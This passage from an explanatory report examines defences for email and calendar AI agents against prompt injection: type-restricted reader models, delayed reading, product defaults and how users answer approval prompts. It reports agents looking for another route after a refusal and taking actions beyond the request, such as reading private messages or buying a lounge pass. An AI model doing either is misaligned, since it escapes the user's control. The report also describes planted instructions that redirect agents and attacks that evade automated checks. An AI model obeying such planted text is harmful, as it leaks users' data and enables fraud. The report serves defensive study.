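*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design, in which the reader model may pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In the paper's calendar agent, the reader turns an email thread into a list of one-hour slots that suit the other person. A second model, which can see the user's calendar but not the emails, decides whether to book a slot or suggest others. The meeting's description goes into the calendar without the second model reading it.

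| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

Jacob and colleagues tested each agent against one prepared attack. That would be weak evidence that a sanitiser works, but this defence relies on a restricted format, and no wording can fit an instruction into a time slot. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks because people explain bugs in sentences, and a list of categories and line numbers leaves out much of the explanation.

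A calendar entry with only a time and a place can therefore restore the guarantee that disarm gives for files, as long as both fields have a limited set of values. With 40 slots in a week and 20 meeting rooms, there are 800 possible entries, and none of them contains an instruction to forward mail. If the sender can type the place, or the agent also reads a title or notes, a stranger can write whole sentences in those fields. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent with a fixed plan to email calendar details to someone called John. Text planted in the calendar can't change the plan, but it can change the contents of the email.

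Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that a value can fit a narrow format and still be false. Software should therefore also compare a supplier's account number with the one already on file.

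## Evidence on making agents wait until a person asks

No filter can reliably remove a plausible lie from an email, but an agent that hasn't read the email can't act on the lie. Developers could have agents wait to read each item until the user asks about it, much as Protected View keeps a document's riskier features off until the reader enables editing. But some of the help an agent offers is useful only if it comes before anyone thinks to ask.

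### What early reading is good for

Mail services have to read messages before their users do for spam filters to be useful. HotHardware's *Billions Of Gmail Users Have A Decision To Make* (2026) points out that Gmail was also sorting mail into categories by keyword before Google added Gemini. In 2023, Google reported that a new way of encoding text, built to handle tricks such as invisible characters and deliberate misspellings, had raised the detection rate of Gmail's spam filter by 38% and cut its false positive rate by 19.4%.

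These are Google's own figures, and they support letting a filter with very little authority read content before anyone asks, but not letting an assistant that can forward mail do so.

The argument for letting an assistant read early is mostly about timing, since a reminder about a bill due today is much less useful tomorrow. Startup Daily's *Gmail’s new ‘AI Inbox’ wants to be an EA for your comms* (2026) explains that AI Inbox works out who matters to the user from how often they exchange emails and what the emails contain. It then moves things like upcoming bills and appointments to the top.

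Figures for how much it helps users when agents read content before being asked are hard to find. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* estimates that Gmail's automatic summaries could be relevant to about 1.5 billion people, but that figure counts potential users and doesn't measure benefits such as bills paid on time.

Accessibility is a good reason for some early reading. A deaf person needs a transcript of a voice message, though a phone could make one after they tap the message, with a short wait. Waiting would be worse for someone with memory problems who relies on an assistant to notice an appointment, because they may never ask. Google Project Zero, whose Pixel 9 attack went through automatic transcription, accepts that processing messages early with AI can sometimes benefit users. It wants phone makers to review how each new feature affects what strangers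 can reach, and to make a deliberate decision about it.

### What waiting takes away from an attacker

An agent that waits reads fewer hostile items, which in the earlier example cut the overall risk from 63.4% to 4.9%.

Waiting also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. If an agent does something odd after the user asks about one invoice, the invoice is probably the cause, whereas any of several dozen messages could be the cause if the agent read the whole inbox overnight.

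If an agent waits until a person asks, each attempt at an attack also depends on someone asking about the message. An agent that reads everything it receives lets attackers try repeatedly and automatically. Neely (2026), in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, compares agents that have their own email addresses with the victim of a $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which the thieves spent months posing as recruiters to get one engineer to install malicious code. This is commentary, not a measurement, but David C also expects attackers to need several tries, and advises developers to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

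Security agencies have concentrated on what agents do after reading. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies, recommends that agents get human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When the agent is unsure, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. A company could follow all this advice and still have an agent read every email on arrival. David C goes further in one respect, writing that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

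### What products do by default

Gmail users who don't want Gemini to review their mail unasked can turn off Gmail's "smart features", according to Android Authority. Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* says this also turns off the Gemini side panel, and eWeek reports that users lose some features connected to Google Tasks and Drive. Users who want Gemini to read their mail only when asked therefore lose one of the places where they can ask.

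OpenClaw's pairing codes hold back unknown senders on most chat apps. The codes expire after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests so that strangers can't flood the owner. However, OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes separate settings for who may start the agent and what text then reaches the model, and the second is open by default. If an approved colleague quotes a stranger's message, the model receives the stranger's words too, unless the owner has restricted the text to approved senders.

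Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot can exclude email from outside the organisation. Microsoft (2026) released a preview of this option in June, left it off by default, and has postponed general release from January to June 2027. It also covers some custom agents that companies publish inside Copilot, according to Microsoft's product roadmap. EchoLeak and ReLeak each began with an email from an outsider, so the exclusion should have kept both emails away from Copilot.

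Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot couldn't find a message from Google about payments, although the message was still in the inbox. The block on external email also covers old messages, so an employee may suddenly get a different answer to the same question. It treats separate parts of one corporate group as external, and it keeps Copilot from using helpful mail sent by trusted partners. The article suggests limiting the block to people whom attackers are likely to target, such as executives.

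Exclusions can also fail. In January 2026, Microsoft found that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails in people's Sent and Drafts folders, despite company policies that should have prevented it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Microsoft has since fixed the bug.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is another optional protection. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it turns off Deep Research and agent mode, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. Apple's feature of the same name blocks risky incoming content, whereas OpenAI's mainly limits what data can leave. OpenAI's mode would have stopped ShadowLeak, which relied on Deep Research. It doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading a hostile instruction in an uploaded file, and it doesn't change the memory setting, so a false claim could still affect later answers. OpenAI's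 *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the mode as "not necessary for most users".

Other products let agents read content before anyone asks but restrict their actions. In September, *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) advised readers not to let Claude send emails without their approval. The next month, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would by default use an automated check instead of asking users to approve each action. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how the check would treat outgoing email.

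| Approach | Example | Default in late 2026 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only on request | Copilot summaries in Outlook | On | The requested thread is hostile |
| Read early, with an off switch | Gmail summaries | Early reading on | A summary repeats a stranger's claim |
| Known senders only | OpenClaw on most chat apps | On | An approved person quotes a stranger |
| Exclude outside mail | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Off | An attacker uses a colleague's account |
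| Restricted mode | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Off | A hostile file distorts an answer |
| Ask before sensitive actions | Gemini Spark | On | The user approves without checking |
| Automated check of actions | Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | On for new sessions | The check misses a harmful action |

The strictest settings are mostly optional, so most users probably don't have them on. Making them optional is understandable, since they remove features people pay for.

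### How people answer approval prompts

Holding actions for approval works only if people refuse the bad ones. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. When Claude asked them to approve a whole plan, they refused 39% of the time.

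Anthropic had a research vendor study how 1,053 paid professional testers respond to a dangerous request. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check had missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. People might pay more attention if they saw only the few requests that the check was unsure about, but the test didn't cover that.

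The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers working on real projects may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. It found a smaller gap in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

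The automated check also has limits. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, built attacks designed to get past it, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. In a Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded with the check on. But attempts against the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it, so there was almost nothing for the check to improve.

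Independent studies also found that people approve prompts without reading them carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used agents said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports had both problems.

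People without a software background did better in an experiment reported in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In another, a model decided which actions to ask about, and it passed on all seven. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

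| Method | Average prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when the user was asked | Excessive actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model chooses what to ask about | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because each prompt described the action in plain language and nobody saw more than 18. Some of the excessive actions were also easy to forgive. When asked about every action, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. The study had no attacker, so the rates don't show how people would respond to a request written to deceive them.

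Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when prompted. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain. Participants felt about equally in control under all three methods, so users are unlikely to notice when their own approvals no longer protect them.

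The contents of the prompt matter too. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Email prompts are easier to read but can leave out the most important fact, which is where the request came from. "Forward this invoice to accounts payable?" looks routine, and in the fraud Sublime found, the address appeared to be inside the user's own company. The user would need to know that the request came from hidden text in a stranger's email.

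Refusing an agent's request once may not stop it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are built to look for another route after a refusal, and that people who keep approving may be tired or under pressure to deliver. An inbox agent that works overnight could add to that strain by leaving 40 requests to approve in the morning. It would be safer to let the agent draft and sort without asking, and to require approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

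### Why a real request can still bring in a stranger's email

Making an agent wait for a request doesn't prevent incidental reading. In Gmail search, for example, Gmail itself picks the emails that Gemini uses to answer. Google says this saves users from having to review individual messages. A person who asks when the electrician is coming may get an answer based partly on an email they have never seen. EchoLeak and ReLeak both worked when users asked ordinary questions like this.

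Broad questions remove most of the benefit of waiting. Someone who asks "Is there anything urgent?" every morning exposes the agent to roughly the same emails as a daily scheduled job would. The main difference is that the person is there to read the answer.

### Tying a request to particular items

A stricter system would let the agent read only the items covered by the user's request. For the question about the electrician, it could work like this:

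1. A model turns the question into search terms before it has seen any email. Ordinary code runs the search, and the model doesn't see the results, because strangers can put instructions in a subject line too.
2. The software selects matching messages from people the user has written to before. It shows the user the sender and subject of any others, and leaves them out unless the user adds them.
3. The mail tool gives the agent only the selected messages. If one of them tells the agent to search for passwords, the tool refuses.
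4. Quoted messages, attachments and linked pages stay closed unless the user selects them too.
5. The permission ends with the conversation. Anything the agent saves keeps a record of which email it came from.

A tired user is safer with this design than with an ordinary approval prompt, where people click "Allow" because the agent can't continue until they do. A user who ignores the list still gets an answer, and the agent reads less.

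The software would have to verify who sent each message, since attackers can forge a sender's address. Even then, an attacker who had taken over the electrician's account would get through. The system would also be awkward for questions that cover hundreds of emails, such as how much the user spent on train tickets this year. For these, the user could approve a group of emails, such as all receipts from one railway company. People seem willing to set limits like this when software suggests them. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants gave permissions with a limited scope 3.5 times as often when the software offered suitable limits.

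No one seems to have published a test of such a system on a real inbox, so it isn't clear how often it would leave out an email the user needed.
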